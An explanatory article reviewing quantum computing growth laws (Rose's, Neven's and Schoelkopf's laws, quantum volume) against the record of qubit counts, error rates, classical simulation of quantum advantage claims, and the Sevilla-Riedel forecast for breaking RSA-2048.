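With error correction, a high physical qubit count can be a disadvantage, because a machine that needs fewer physical qubits for the same number of equally good logical qubits is cheaper and easier to run. D-Wave's targets for general-purpose machines accordingly switch from physical to logical qubits. The Quantum Insider's *D-Wave’s New Gate-Model Roadmap Puts Pin in 2032 For 100 Logical-Qubit System* (2026) lists 17 physical qubits for 2026, 49 for 2027 and 181 for 2028, then 10 logical qubits for 2030 and 100 for 2032. The first two numbers match the sizes of the two smallest standard versions of the surface code, a common error-correcting code. D-Wave also hopes to make each increase in code size reduce errors much more, which, according to Pulse 2.0's *D-Wave Quantum*, would let it use fewer physical qubits.

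The qubit count was still a reasonable measure in the early years, because it was easy to check and builders were trying to raise it. An ordinary computer can simulate a few dozen qubits exactly, so a general-purpose quantum computer needed more than that to offer any advantage. The count is a better measure for annealers, because the number of qubits directly limits the size of the problem. Ezratty accordingly exempts analogue machines, which include annealers, from his judgement that most large qubit counts are unusable.

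In 2012, Jurvetson thought the "steady qubit march" was less of a risk than the relationship between the number of qubits and performance. He was right about performance, but the two risks were connected, because builders had less reason to add more qubits once the quality of the qubits limited what a machine could do.

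## Neven's law: doubly exponential gains over ordinary computers

Unlike Rose's law, which describes the number of qubits, Neven's law describes how much work an ordinary (or classical) computer would need to reproduce a quantum computer's results. Hartmut Neven, who heads Google's quantum computing laboratory, said at a company symposium in May 2019 that quantum computers were gaining on classical ones at a "doubly exponential" rate.

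Neven's evidence came from about three months of checks at Google. According to Quanta Magazine, the team ran a calculation on its best quantum chip in December 2018 and reproduced it on a laptop. In January it ran the same test on an improved chip and needed a powerful desktop computer to check the result. By February no computer in the building was powerful enough, and Neven had to ask for more time on Google's server network, where the jobs used a million processors. He attributed the progress to falling error rates, which let his engineers build larger chips.

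Neven also told the magazine "we think we will achieve it in 2019", where "it" was a calculation that no classical computer could do. Google announced such a calculation that October, so the forecast looked right for a while.

Neven's claim was incomplete as a growth law, though, because he gave no doubling time. Rossi and Gonzalez-Zalba, two quantum hardware researchers, objected in The Conversation that he had only a handful of prototypes from a year or less, and that so few points could fit many patterns of growth. The published record contains even less data, with only three sizes of classical computer and no run times.

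### Earlier versions

Before the idea was called Neven's law, *Quantum Computers*, a 2004 paper, argued that if the number of qubits doubled every 18 months, speed would much more than double, because each extra qubit doubles it.

The physicist Jonathan Dowling made the argument in a 2013 book. He assumed that the number of qubits would double every few years, so the number of combinations of 0s and 1s they can hold would grow faster than exponentially. After Neven's law made the news, Dowling (2019) reprinted the passage in *On The Dowling-"Neven" Law* and proposed adding his own name to the law. He thought the observation was trivial for experts, who had known for 30 years that a quantum computer's power grows exponentially with its number of qubits.

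Unlike Neven, Dowling gave dates. He expected about 1,000 entangled ions by 2020 and a billion qubits by 2080, a doubling every three years. The first date was far too early. Honeywell's 2020 ion-based computer had 10 qubits, according to Ezratty, and its successor Helios has 98.

### Why the cost could grow doubly exponentially

The most direct way to simulate N qubits is to store one number for every combination of 0s and 1s, which takes 2^N numbers. At eight bytes each, 30 qubits need 8.6 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Forty qubits need 8.8 terabytes, and 53 need 72 petabytes (72 million gigabytes). The cost C of the simulation is therefore roughly

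C = 2^N.

Suppose that the number of qubits starts at N₀ and doubles every T years. After t years it is N₀ × 2^(t/T), and the cost is

C(t) = 2^(N₀ × 2^(t/T)).

If a quantum computer starts with 10 qubits and the number doubles every year, the computation an ordinary computer needs to simulate it grows from 2^10 to 2^20, 2^40 and 2^80. That is an increase from about a thousand to a million, a trillion and a trillion trillion.

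The result depends on N growing exponentially. If engineers add a fixed number of qubits each year, the amount of computation required is 2^(N₀ + at), where a is the number added, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Andrew Childs, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, doubted the law because classical computers and algorithms also improve. Faster hardware alone makes little difference, because doubling classical speed every two years offsets only one extra qubit every two years. Better algorithms are a more serious problem for the law because they can reduce the exponent.

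### Qubit numbers

Google's best-known chips had 53 qubits in October 2019 and 105 in December 2024. Those two points fit a doubling every 5.2 years and an increase of 10 qubits a year equally well. The two curves give 77 and 81 qubits for mid-2022, when Google's chip had 72. They differ widely only later. By the end of 2034, doubling would give about 390 qubits and the steady increase about 210.

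Google's record therefore doesn't show whether N is growing exponentially, as Neven's law requires. If N instead grew by a steady 10 qubits a year, the computation needed to simulate the quantum computer could still increase about 1,000-fold annually, but that growth would be exponential rather than doubly exponential, as the law predicts.

The faster rates proposed in 2019 have clearly failed. Quantum Computing Report (2019) described the law as a doubling of capability about every 12 months. If Google's qubit count had grown at that rate, its 2024 chip, Willow, would have had about 1,900 qubits. Dowling wrote that the number of superconducting qubits was doubling every six months, which would have given Willow 68,000.

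### Errors

Extra qubits make a quantum computer harder to simulate only if they work well enough. Google's usual test is random circuit sampling, in which the machine applies randomly chosen gates and then measures its qubits, producing a string of 0s and 1s. The strings have no use, but some are more likely than others, and calculating which ones takes a great deal of computation on a classical computer.

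Errors gradually make this pattern random. Fidelity measures how much of it survives, and is 1 if the machine reaches exactly the intended quantum state and close to 0 if the result is random. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, approximates it as e^(−εNd), where ε is the error rate and d is the depth, or number of layers of gates. If N doubles at a fixed depth, the error rate has to halve to keep the fidelity the same.

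Low fidelity also makes classical simulation easier, because the simulation only has to produce samples as bad as the quantum computer's. Google's fidelity in 2019 was about 0.2 per cent, and the best simulation methods can match that with roughly 0.2 per cent of the work needed for perfect samples.

The law has held up well on this premise. The error rate of Google's two-qubit gates fell from about 0.6 per cent in 2019 to 0.4 per cent in 2023 and 0.15 per cent on Willow, so the number of qubits multiplied by the error rate fell from 0.32 to 0.28 to 0.16. Quantinuum's ion machines do better, with fidelities of around 10 per cent in the same kind of test.

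The mathematician Gil Kalai had expected errors to stop the trend. In *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019), he argued that the best gates were already close to an upper limit, and that Neven's law "does not reflect reality". A fourfold improvement is consistent with that limit, because Kalai said only that gates a hundred times better were out of reach. But the sampling experiments since 2019 are strong evidence against his further claim that gates would never be good enough for a quantum computer to outperform classical ones.

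### Depth and layout

The 2^N scaling of classical simulation is only an upper limit. Gates usually act on neighbouring qubits, so entanglement takes many layers of gates to spread, and a simulator can exploit this to reduce the computation needed.

An experiment by IBM and the University of Chicago in July 2026 shows how much difference it can make. The circuit had 70 qubits in a line and 70 layers of two-qubit gates. Within weeks, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) reported in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* that they had simulated the experiment.

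A conventional simulation stores the state of all 70 qubits and moves forward in time. Manabe and colleagues instead started at one end of the line and moved along it, keeping a record of what happened at one position over the whole run. Each pair of neighbours interacts only every second layer, so the record needed 2^35 numbers rather than 2^70. With this method, doubling the number of qubits at the same depth only doubles the computation.

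IBM's quantum computer took 16.1 minutes to produce 2,051 output strings. The team used 256 Nvidia H100 GPUs to calculate the probabilities of all these strings, which took 37.3 minutes. They estimated that the GPUs could generate samples of similar quality in 10.6 minutes.

IBM responded by joining the ends of the line. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised experiment, which has 64 qubits in a ring and 73 layers. The new circuit has six fewer qubits than the old one but is much harder to simulate, because a simulator that moves around a ring has to track two boundaries instead of one, which makes the record far larger. Manabe and colleagues consider the new circuit out of reach of their method.

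Google arranges its qubits in a two-dimensional grid, which is also harder to simulate than a line. But at a fixed circuit depth, the entanglement between two halves of the chip can grow only with the length of the cut between them, which is proportional to the square root of N. If N doubled every five years, the exponent in the computation needed to simulate the chip would double only every ten. Google has partly avoided this limit by using deeper circuits, with 20 layers in 2019 and 32 in 2023.

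### The 10,000-year estimate

Google's 2019 experiment is the best test of the last premise, which concerns the classical algorithm. Google's 53-qubit Sycamore chip produced a million samples in about 200 seconds. Google estimated that a classical system with a million processor cores would need 10,000 years to do the same.

That same month, IBM replied that the Summit supercomputer could do the calculation in 2.5 days, and with much better fidelity, by storing the full quantum state on its hard drives. IBM never ran it, but other groups soon found faster methods. The other figures in the table come from Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Advantage*. Most of these researchers work for Multiverse Computing, which has a commercial interest in one of the main classical techniques.

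| Year | Classical system | Time | Run in full? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A million processor cores (Google) | 10,000 years | No |
| 2019 | Summit with hard drives (IBM) | 2.5 days | No |
| 2020 | Summit, with a better order of calculation | 195 days | No |
| 2021 | GPU cluster | 5 days | Yes, but with correlated samples |
| 2021 | 512 GPUs | 15 hours | Yes |
| 2024 | 1,432 GPUs | 86.4 seconds | Yes |

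Most of these methods represent the circuit as a tensor network, a set of linked tables of numbers. Multiplying the tables together gives the probability of an output string, and the order of multiplication can greatly change how much computation is needed. The team that needed 15 hours also took advantage of the low fidelity of Google's chip by deleting eight links from the network. Each deletion halved the fidelity, leaving it at about 1/256, which was still higher than the chip's.

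Google's claim held for about five years, until the 2024 simulation produced three million samples in less than half the time Sycamore had taken to produce one million.

Between the first and last rows of the table, the time fell by a factor of nearly four billion, equivalent to 32 doublings in speed. Moore's law would have provided two or three doublings. Childs was clearly right that algorithms matter, but much of the gain came from correcting a poor first estimate. If IBM's reply was right, it alone cut the estimate by a factor of 1.5 million within days, and the remaining improvement was about 2,500-fold.

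Classical methods have not caught up with the larger experiments. In the December 2026 version of the paper, Hangleiter finds that Google's 2019 experiment is still the only random circuit sampling claim that anyone has simulated. A 56-qubit Chinese experiment from 2021 could feasibly be simulated, but Google's 70-qubit experiment from 2023 could not. The best classical algorithms still take exponentially longer as circuits become wider and deeper together.

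Hangleiter concludes that quantum computers have achieved an advantage, although fewer than half of the colleagues in an informal poll agreed. One reason for doubt is that nobody can check the largest experiments directly, because checking them requires the same calculation that is too hard for classical computers. Researchers instead estimate the fidelity from smaller or simpler circuits. Later simulations confirmed the estimate Google made this way in 2019.

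### Willow and Neven's defence

Neven repeated his claim when Google introduced Willow in December 2024. The chip took under five minutes to complete a sampling task that, according to Google's *Meet Willow, our state-of-the-art quantum chip*, would take the Frontier supercomputer 10^25 years. Google had learned from IBM's reply, and for this estimate it assumed that Frontier could use its hard drives without losing speed.

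Neven expected classical computers to keep improving at this task, as they had after 2019. But he argued that they would not catch up, because quantum processors "are peeling away at a double exponential rate".

The first part of this defence is strong, since another four-billion-fold improvement in classical methods would still leave Frontier needing more than 10^15 years. The second part doesn't follow, because a gap can become enormous through ordinary exponential growth.

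Under Neven's law, the number of doublings per year should itself keep rising. One rough check is to compare the 86 seconds that a classical system now needs for the 2019 task with the 10^25 years for Willow's. The ratio is about 2^101, or roughly 20 doublings a year over five years. Adjusting for Frontier's larger size would add only a few doublings in total.

The pace was apparently much faster in early 2019. Going from a laptop with eight processor cores to a million processors in about two months is 17 doublings, or about 100 a year if the run times were similar. Those months may have been unusually fast because engineers were fixing the easiest problems with a new chip. Even so, growth seems to have slowed since Neven announced the law, although the law predicts that it should have accelerated.

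### Quantum Echoes

In 2025 Google used Willow for a different kind of test, called Quantum Echoes. The machine runs a random circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures another qubit. Without the disturbance, the backward run would undo the forward run exactly, so the measurement shows how far the disturbance has spread. In the harder, second-order version, the machine runs this sequence twice.

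The result is a single number rather than a random string, so a second quantum computer could check it. Google took 2.1 hours per circuit to measure the second-order quantity on 65 qubits and estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need 3.2 years, about 13,000 times as long.

For random circuit sampling, the same chip's advantage over Frontier was a factor of about 10^30, so the estimated lead of a quantum computer depends strongly on the task. Judging by Google's main claims of 2019 and 2025, the lead would even have shrunk, because the 2019 claim of 200 seconds against 10,000 years is a factor of 1.6 billion, larger than the factor claimed in 2025. A single growth law for the gap between quantum and classical computers makes little sense unless the task stays the same.

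A 13,000-fold lead is also small enough that better algorithms could erase it, but so far they haven't. Bermejo, Villalonga and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, tested a method that had been used to refute several earlier claims of quantum advantage in *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment*. With moderate computing resources, the method failed on two circuits with only 23 qubits.

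Classical computers do much better on the first-order version. Bermejo and colleagues report that one method reproduced it for up to 40 qubits and should work for 95 with substantial resources. In November 2026, *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC⁽¹⁾ in 1D* (2026) gave an efficient method for the first-order quantity when the qubits form a line. Google's claim concerns the second-order quantity on a grid. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) explains that one of the classical shortcuts does not work for higher orders because they are much more sensitive to added noise.

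### Other claims up to 2026

Some experiments with more qubits than Willow have been easier to simulate. In 2023 IBM used a 127-qubit chip to model a magnetic material, and simulations on ordinary computers soon reproduced the results. Each qubit on the chip connects to few others, and the layout has few small loops, which makes the chip easier to simulate with tensor networks.

D-Wave made a much larger claim for its annealers, estimating that Frontier would need millions of years to match its largest simulations of magnetic materials. According to Kshetrimayum and colleagues, newer tensor-network methods were more accurate than the annealer on two of the layouts tested and about as accurate on a third. For a fixed annealing time, the computing resources these methods need grow only in proportion to the number of qubits. Hernández (2026), in *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor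 networks*, likewise reports that classical computation was more accurate for some of these problems.

Researchers continue to claim quantum advantage. IBM and the software company Qedma announced that they had simulated materials using up to 74 qubits, and that several leading classical methods failed to give consistent answers for the same simulations (IBM 2026). That is good evidence against the methods they tried, though an untried classical method might still work. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* describes a public tracker where researchers can submit such claims and others can challenge them.

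Quantinuum has avoided this problem with a game in which no classical player can match the quantum score. A referee secretly selects half of all strings of a given length and gives the player a superposition of them (Swayne, 2026, *Game On*). The player has to name a string from the other half. A classical player can measure the superposition to learn one string to avoid, but this hardly helps. A quantum player can transform the superposition into a superposition of the correct answers.

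Quantinuum beat the best possible classical score using up to 55 qubits, and its lead grew exponentially with the length of the strings. The limit on the classical score is a mathematical theorem, so no better algorithm can overturn the result. But the game compares scores rather than computing times, so it can't provide data for Neven's law.

### From state space to useful speed

Even if the computing resources needed to simulate a quantum computer did grow doubly exponentially, the machine's usefulness might not. Ezratty calls the double exponential "misleading" because a larger state space doesn't automatically make an algorithm faster. Only a few quantum algorithms offer an exponential speedup, and those need error correction, which requires many extra qubits and much more time. Rossi and Gonzalez-Zalba warned that error correction could make a machine much more complex without adding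 much computing power.

Quantum Computing Report objects that Neven's law compares quantum computers with classical computers simulating them, a task for which classical computers are poorly suited. Moore instead compared each generation of chips with the one before.

Quantum Computing Report illustrates the difference with factoring, the best-known use of a quantum computer. If a machine with 100 qubits can factor a 25-bit number, a machine with 200 qubits could factor a 50-bit number. So if the number of qubits grows exponentially, the length of the numbers these machines can factor also grows exponentially, but not doubly exponentially.

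Quantum Computing Report also expected the comparison with classical computers to become irrelevant once quantum computers had overtaken them. That is true of random circuit sampling, where nobody benefits if the time a classical computer would need rises from 10^25 to 10^30 years. The comparison still matters for tasks like Quantum Echoes, because a better classical algorithm could make the quantum computer unnecessary.

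## Schoelkopf's law and quantum volume: the quality of qubits

Under Schoelkopf's law, the coherence times of superconducting qubits, or how long each qubit stays usable, improve tenfold about every three years. Rose's law, by contrast, concerns the number of qubits. Schoelkopf's law is named after Robert Schoelkopf, a Yale physicist whose group designed several long-lived qubits. Isaac Chuang of MIT recalled that the law "started as a joke" but that researchers now used it in their papers (Bend Bulletin, *Yale professors race Google and IBM to the first quantum computer*, 2017).

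A tenfold gain every three years is a factor of 2.15 a year, or a doubling every 11 months. The first superconducting qubit, in 1999, kept its state for about a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so after t years the law gives a coherence time of

τ(t) = 1 nanosecond × 10^(t/3).

In 2026, t is 27, so the coherence time should be 10^9 nanoseconds, or one second. The best superconducting qubits stay coherent for only a millisecond or two.

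### The record since 1999

Physicists measure coherence by two times, T1 and T2. T1, the lifetime, is how long a qubit typically takes to lose its energy and drop from 1 to 0. Noise also gradually scrambles a superposition's phase, the timing relation between its 0 and 1 parts. T2 is how long the superposition survives both effects. It is at most twice T1 and often much shorter.

The table compares the law with the best T2 in selected years. The first two values come from *Superconducting Qubits Are Getting Serious* (Steffen, 2011), and the third from *Superconducting qubit in waveguide cavity with coherence time approaching 0.1ms* (Rigetti and Poletto, 2012). The value for 2019 comes from *High-Coherence Fluxonium Qubit* (Nguyen, Lin and colleagues, 2019), and the last from Ezratty.

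| Year | Best T2 (microseconds) | Schoelkopf's law (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2011 | 20 | 10 |
| 2012 | 95 | 22 |
| 2019 | over 400 | 4,600 |
| 2021 | 1,480 | 22,000 |

Up to 2012, T2 grew slightly faster than the law predicts, increasing tenfold every 2.6 years. It then took nine years to grow 16-fold, or tenfold every seven and a half years. Progress since 2021 has been slower still. The review *Materials for Quantum Information Science* (September 2026) puts the total improvement since 1999 at six orders of magnitude, whereas the law predicts nine.

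The history is different for the lifetime T1. *Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2020) lists a qubit with a T1 of 8,100 microseconds in 2014, about 80 times the law's value for that year. Even that is less than a hundredth of the one second that the law requires for 2026. Mixing T1 and T2 in one record series can make the law look much better or worse in a given year.

### The design changes behind the jumps

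A superconducting qubit is an electrical circuit with distinct energy levels, like an atom's, and the lowest two serve as 0 and 1. The circuit contains a Josephson junction, a thin insulating barrier between two superconductors, which makes the levels unevenly spaced. If the levels were evenly spaced, a microwave pulse that moved the qubit from 0 to 1 would also push it to higher levels.

The 1999 qubit stored its state as the presence or absence of an extra pair of electrons on a tiny piece of superconductor, so any stray charge nearby disturbed it. Schoelkopf and his colleagues largely solved this problem in 2007 with the transmon, which adds a large capacitor to the circuit. *Superconducting Qubits* (Kjaergaard, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) explains that the capacitor makes the qubit exponentially less sensitive to charge. But it also makes the qubit's energy levels almost evenly spaced,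 so engineers have to control the pulses more carefully.

The next jump came from making the qubit bigger. Much of the energy loss happens in thin surface layers, which don't thicken as the device grows, so a larger device stores a smaller share of its energy there. In 2011 the Yale group enlarged the capacitor 10 to 100 times. Such a large circuit would radiate its energy away like an antenna, so the group enclosed it in a metal cavity. According to Steffen, T1 reached 60 microseconds, compared with 1 to 5 for other good qubits at the time. A year later Rigetti and Poletto raised T2 to 95 microseconds by removing stray photons from the cavity.

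The fluxonium, which uses many junctions instead of one or two, set the 2019 and 2021 records in the table. ScienceAlert reported the 2021 result as 1.43 milliseconds and called it ten times the previous record, but it was less than four times as long as the 2019 record.

Most companies use flat transmons, which they can print on a chip without individual cavities. Recent gains in these qubits have come from better materials. *New material platform for superconducting transmon qubits* (2020) reports that replacing niobium with tantalum raised T1 from a previous best of 114 microseconds to more than 300. In *2D transmons with lifetimes and coherence times exceeding 1 millisecond* (2025), Bland, Bahrami and colleagues then replaced the sapphire under the tantalum with very pure silicon and reached 1,680 microseconds.

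Flat transmons alone have improved much more steadily than the overall record suggests. Their best T1 was 1.2 microseconds in 2010 and grew 1,400-fold over the next 15 years, or tenfold every 4.8 years. That is slower than Schoelkopf's law but still a doubling every year and a half. The overall record grew more slowly over this period because other designs had already made much of this progress by 2012.

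William Oliver of MIT attributed the long-run trend to a combination of design, materials and fabrication. "There was no one thing that we did that suddenly just made everything work," he told Vasconcelos (2020), in *Quantum Computing @ MIT*. Chuang, who was also interviewed, expected the growth to taper off, and it has.

### Laboratory records and working chips

The 1,680 microseconds is the highest single measurement of the best qubit, and all the qubits measured were on test chips rather than in working computers. The best qubit averaged 1,000 microseconds over 88 hours, and the average across 45 qubits was 450 microseconds.

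Early records were even less typical. Oliver recalled that in a batch of ten flux qubits, a popular design of the mid-2000s, two might have great coherence times and four would not work at all. Steffen's chart of the trend therefore shows the best coherence times separately from the reproducible ones.

A slow qubit can also make a record look better than it is. Martinis and Megrant (2014), in *UCSB final report for the CSQ program*, note that a 2 GHz transmon is about three times slower than a typical one at 5 to 6 GHz, so they would divide its coherence time by three. Physicists correct for this with the quality factor, Q = 2π × frequency × T1. Bland and colleagues report a Q of 25 million for their best measurement, which implies a frequency of about 2.4 GHz. At 5 GHz, the same Q would give a T1 of 800 microseconds.

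By this fairer measure, the results of 2026 are similar to those of the year before. *Beta Tantalum Transmon Qubits with Quality Factors Approaching 10 Million* (2026) reports quality factors about level with the average of 9.7 million across the 45 qubits of Bland and colleagues. A Q of 10 million at 5 GHz corresponds to a lifetime of about 320 microseconds.

*Quantum information processing with superconducting circuits* (2016) reports that coherence times are often considerably shorter than the records in working circuits with many qubits. Ezratty lists a T1 of 300 microseconds for IBM's 127-qubit Sherbrooke processor, which he calls excellent. Google reported nearly 100 microseconds for its 105-qubit Willow chip in 2024, about five times the figure for its previous generation. Schoelkopf's law gives one second for 2026, more than 3,000 times Sherbrooke's T1.

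Williams (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 20 Second Qubits*, reports Microsoft's claim of far longer lifetimes for a different kind of qubit, averaging 20 seconds across the 12 qubits on its second Majorana chip. These qubits are meant to resist noise by spreading information between the ends of tiny superconducting wires. A long lifetime is useful evidence that this works, but a computer also needs accurate gates. Counting these qubits would save Schoelkopf's law only by changing the kind of qubit it covers, and single atoms and ions could keep their states for seconds long before this chip was made.

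### Two-qubit gate error

Longer coherence reduces errors because a qubit is less likely to decay during a gate. Martinis and Megrant estimate that decay alone gives a one-qubit gate an error equal to the gate time divided by three times T1. A tenfold increase in T1 therefore cuts this error to a tenth but leaves errors from imperfect control unchanged. Bland and colleagues achieved a one-qubit gate error of 6.4 in 100,000 and attribute part of it to drift in their electronics.

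Two-qubit gate error matters more, and forecasts of code-breaking machines also depend on it. Kjaergaard and colleagues report that in laboratories, the error on superconducting chips with several qubits first fell below 1 per cent in 2014. *Characterization and Comparison of Energy Relaxation in Fluxonium Qubits* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment with an error below 0.1 per cent. The error therefore fell roughly tenfold in ten years, halving about every three years.

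Whole chips have improved at a similar rate but remain behind. Oliver said in 2018 that most groups had errors of 1 to 5 per cent, and Ezratty found that commercial machines clustered around 1 per cent in early 2023. Errors on Google's chips fell fourfold between 2019 and Willow, halving every 2.6 years. IBM planned to reach 0.1 per cent with its Heron processor in 2023. In 2025 it announced that 57 of the 176 qubit pairs on a revised Heron had errors below that level.

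Trapped-ion qubits are still more accurate. In October 2025 IonQ, an American maker of trapped-ion computers, announced an error rate of 0.01 per cent in the laboratory, about an eighth of the average on Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios.

Manufacturers' figures also tend to be flattering. Ezratty reports large gaps between the errors companies announce and those customers measure over the internet. One reason is that a gate can work well alone but disturb its neighbours when many gates run at once.

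Halving the error every three years is slow compared with Schoelkopf's law, but error correction magnifies the benefit. Bland and colleagues calculate that halving the physical error rate would make a logical qubit in one large version of the surface code about 10,000 times more reliable.

### How quantum volume works

Quantum volume, which IBM introduced in its current form in 2019, combines the number of qubits and their accuracy in one figure. To measure it, a tester runs random circuits on N qubits with N layers of gates. Each layer pairs the qubits at random and applies a random two-qubit gate to each pair.

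An ordinary computer then calculates the probability of every possible output string. The half of the strings with the highest probabilities are called heavy outputs. A perfect quantum computer would produce them about 85 per cent of the time, and one that produced pure noise would do so 50 per cent of the time. The machine passes if it produces them more than two-thirds of the time, with enough runs to rule out luck. For the largest N that passes,

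quantum volume = 2^N.

Quantum volume is by definition a power of two. The formula reflects roughly how much computation an ordinary computer needs to simulate N qubits, but it also means that adding one qubit and one layer doubles the score.

A rough calculation shows how gate errors limit N. A random gate on two qubits takes up to three of the machine's basic two-qubit gates, so the circuit needs about 1.5 × N² of them. The machine passes if about half of its runs are error-free. With an error rate of ε per gate, this gives N ≈ 0.7/√ε, or 22 for an error rate of 0.1 per cent.

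Doubling N therefore requires a fourfold cut in the error rate. But raising N from 25 to 26 doubles the quantum volume and requires a cut of only about 8 per cent.

Quantum volume is defined as 2^N, so steady increases in N produce exponential growth. In Ezratty's table of machines, N rose from 2 on an IBM machine in 2017 to 15 on a Quantinuum machine in early 2023, or about 2.2 a year. Quantum volume therefore grew from 4 to 32,768, doubling about every five and a half months. Under an earlier IBM definition, which squared N instead, the gain would have been only 56-fold.

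The table also lists an exponent of 22 for an IonQ machine in 2020, but that was the company's expectation, not a measurement by IBM's method.

### IBM's aim and Honeywell's promise

In 2019 IBM said that quantum volume would have to at least double every year for quantum computers to gain an advantage during the 2020s. Quantum volume is written as 2^N, so doubling it raises N by one. IBM kept up this pace from 2017 to 2021, when N rose from 2 to 7, and in 2022 it announced a quantum volume of 512, or 2^9. It appears to have published no higher figure since. Yearly doubling from 2017 would have reached 2^11 in 2026, so IBM is now behind the pace it set.

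In March 2020 Honeywell, an industrial company that also built ion-based quantum computers, made a bolder promise to raise quantum volume tenfold every year for five years. This requires N to grow by about 3.3 a year. Honeywell reached a quantum volume of 64 that June, and its quantum business became part of Quantinuum in 2021. The table tracks the promise from the June 2020 figure, using the companies' announcements.

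| Middle of the year | Promised | Best result announced by July |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 64 | 64 |
| 2021 | 640 | 1,024 |
| 2022 | 6,400 | 4,096 |
| 2023 | 64,000 | 524,288 |
| 2024 | 640,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 2025 | 6.4 million | 8,388,608 |

Quantinuum kept the promise, apart from a delay of a few months in 2022. In September 2025 it announced a quantum volume of 2^25, or about 34 million. The earlier trend added 2.2 a year to the exponent. Extending it from 15 in early 2023 gives an exponent between 20 and 21, so that forecast of quantum volume was about 20 times too low.

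The promise was easier to keep than it sounds. Between June 2020 and September 2025, quantum volume grew about 500,000-fold, but the largest circuit that passed the test grew only about fourfold in each dimension, from 6 qubits and 6 layers to 25 of each.

### When the answers become too hard to check

The test stops working when an ordinary computer can no longer calculate which outputs are heavy. Ezratty puts the limit at about 54 qubits. The tester must repeat the calculation for a hundred or more circuits, so computing time will become a problem well before that. Quantinuum has added an average of 3.6 a year to the exponent of its quantum volume since 2020. At that rate, the exponent would reach 54 around 2033.

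IBM had a more immediate reason to look for another measure, because the extra qubits on its larger chips did little to raise their quantum volume. In 2023 it introduced layer fidelity, which measures the errors of gates running at the same time along a chain of about 100 qubits. Testers combine measurements on small groups of qubits, so they don't have to simulate the whole chain. Because the gates run at the same time, layer fidelity also accounts for gates that work well only when their neighbours are idle.

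Other measures test machines on practical problems. The Q-score, from the French company Atos, is the size of the largest network that a machine can usefully split into two groups with as many links as possible between them. According to Ezratty, analogue machines scored 70 to 140 in early 2023 and gate-based ones scored less than 20, although one of the analogue results came from a simulation. He thought the record was too short to show a trend.

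Companies increasingly report the error rates of logical qubits. Hughes reports that Quantinuum's record of November 2026 suggests reliable machines may need far fewer qubits than people had thought. Logical error rates are closer to what users will need, but they are hard to turn into a growth law because companies report them differently. One company may give the error per gate and another the error per round of correction, and some discard the runs in which they detect a fault.

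### Why qubit number and quality belong together

The case for a combined measure is that a quantum computer needs both enough qubits and good enough qubits. Riverlane, a British quantum computing company, points out that a desktop calculator can simulate one perfect qubit, while a large array of poor qubits produces only noise. In Ezratty's table, IBM's 127-qubit machine of 2022 had a quantum volume of 2^6, while Honeywell's 10-qubit machine had reached 2^10 a year earlier.

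Error correction makes the two even harder to separate. Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher at Google, uses a simple model of one code in which the lifetime L of the encoded information is

L = C × λ^q,

where q is the number of physical qubits, λ measures their quality and C is a constant. If λ is 2, going from 10 to 20 qubits makes the lifetime 1,024 times longer. With 10 qubits, raising λ from 2 to 4 has exactly the same effect. But if λ is only 1.1, ten more qubits make the lifetime just 2.6 times longer, and below 1 they shorten it.

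If the number of qubits doubled every year at a constant λ above 1, the lifetime of a logical qubit would grow doubly exponentially. A forecast from qubit numbers or gate errors alone could miss a sudden improvement in logical qubits, because progress would look slow until there were enough qubits and gate errors were low enough.

Quantum volume combines the two in a way that doesn't suit every use. Its circuits have as many layers as qubits, so a machine that can run thousands of layers on a few qubits scores no higher for it. It also doesn't measure speed, and superconducting machines are much faster than ion machines. Martinis and Megrant thought it was "almost impossible" to summarize even a single qubit's performance in one number.

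## The Sevilla and Riedel forecast: when quantum computers could break RSA-2048

Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded Epoch AI, and the physicist Jess Riedel also combined the number and quality of qubits into one figure, then extrapolated it to get dates. In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020), they estimated a less than 5 per cent chance that a machine able to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, would exist before 2039.

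### What breaking RSA-2048 involves

To set up RSA encryption, a computer multiplies two large secret prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes. In RSA-2048 the product has 2,048 bits, or up to 617 decimal digits, as Farkas (2026) explains in *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*.

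Ordinary computers are far from factoring RSA-2048. An Anthropic researcher set the current record, 896 bits, in September 2026 using Claude and idle GPUs (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* estimates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit number by the same method.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a much faster way to factor numbers, using a quantum computer. His method relies on the repeating remainders left when successive powers of one number are divided by the number to be factored. For 15, the powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1, then 2 again, a period of four. Raising 2 to half the period gives 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For a 617-digit number, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum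 computer can instead calculate the remainders for a superposition of exponents and extract the period from the result.

According to *Is RSA broken?*, 21 is the largest number anyone has factored so far with Shor's algorithm on real hardware. Breaking RSA-2048 would take billions of gates, so the computer would need error correction.

### The index of generalized logical qubits

Sevilla and Riedel asked how many logical qubits a machine could support if it used the surface code. The size of a surface code is its distance d, and a code of distance d can correct (d − 1)/2 errors at once. In their version, one logical qubit takes (2d − 1)² physical qubits and has an error rate of about

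p_L = √10 × p × (p/p_th)^((d−1)/2),

where p is the two-qubit gate error and p_th is the threshold, about 1 per cent. Below the threshold, a larger code makes the logical qubit more reliable. Above it, the extra qubits add more errors than the code can remove.

They required a logical error rate of 10^−18, low enough for computations of about a trillion steps. Solving for d gives the number of generalized logical qubits, N_L, for a machine with N_P physical ones:

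N_L = N_P / [4 × log(√10 × p/p_L) / log(p_th/p) + 1]².

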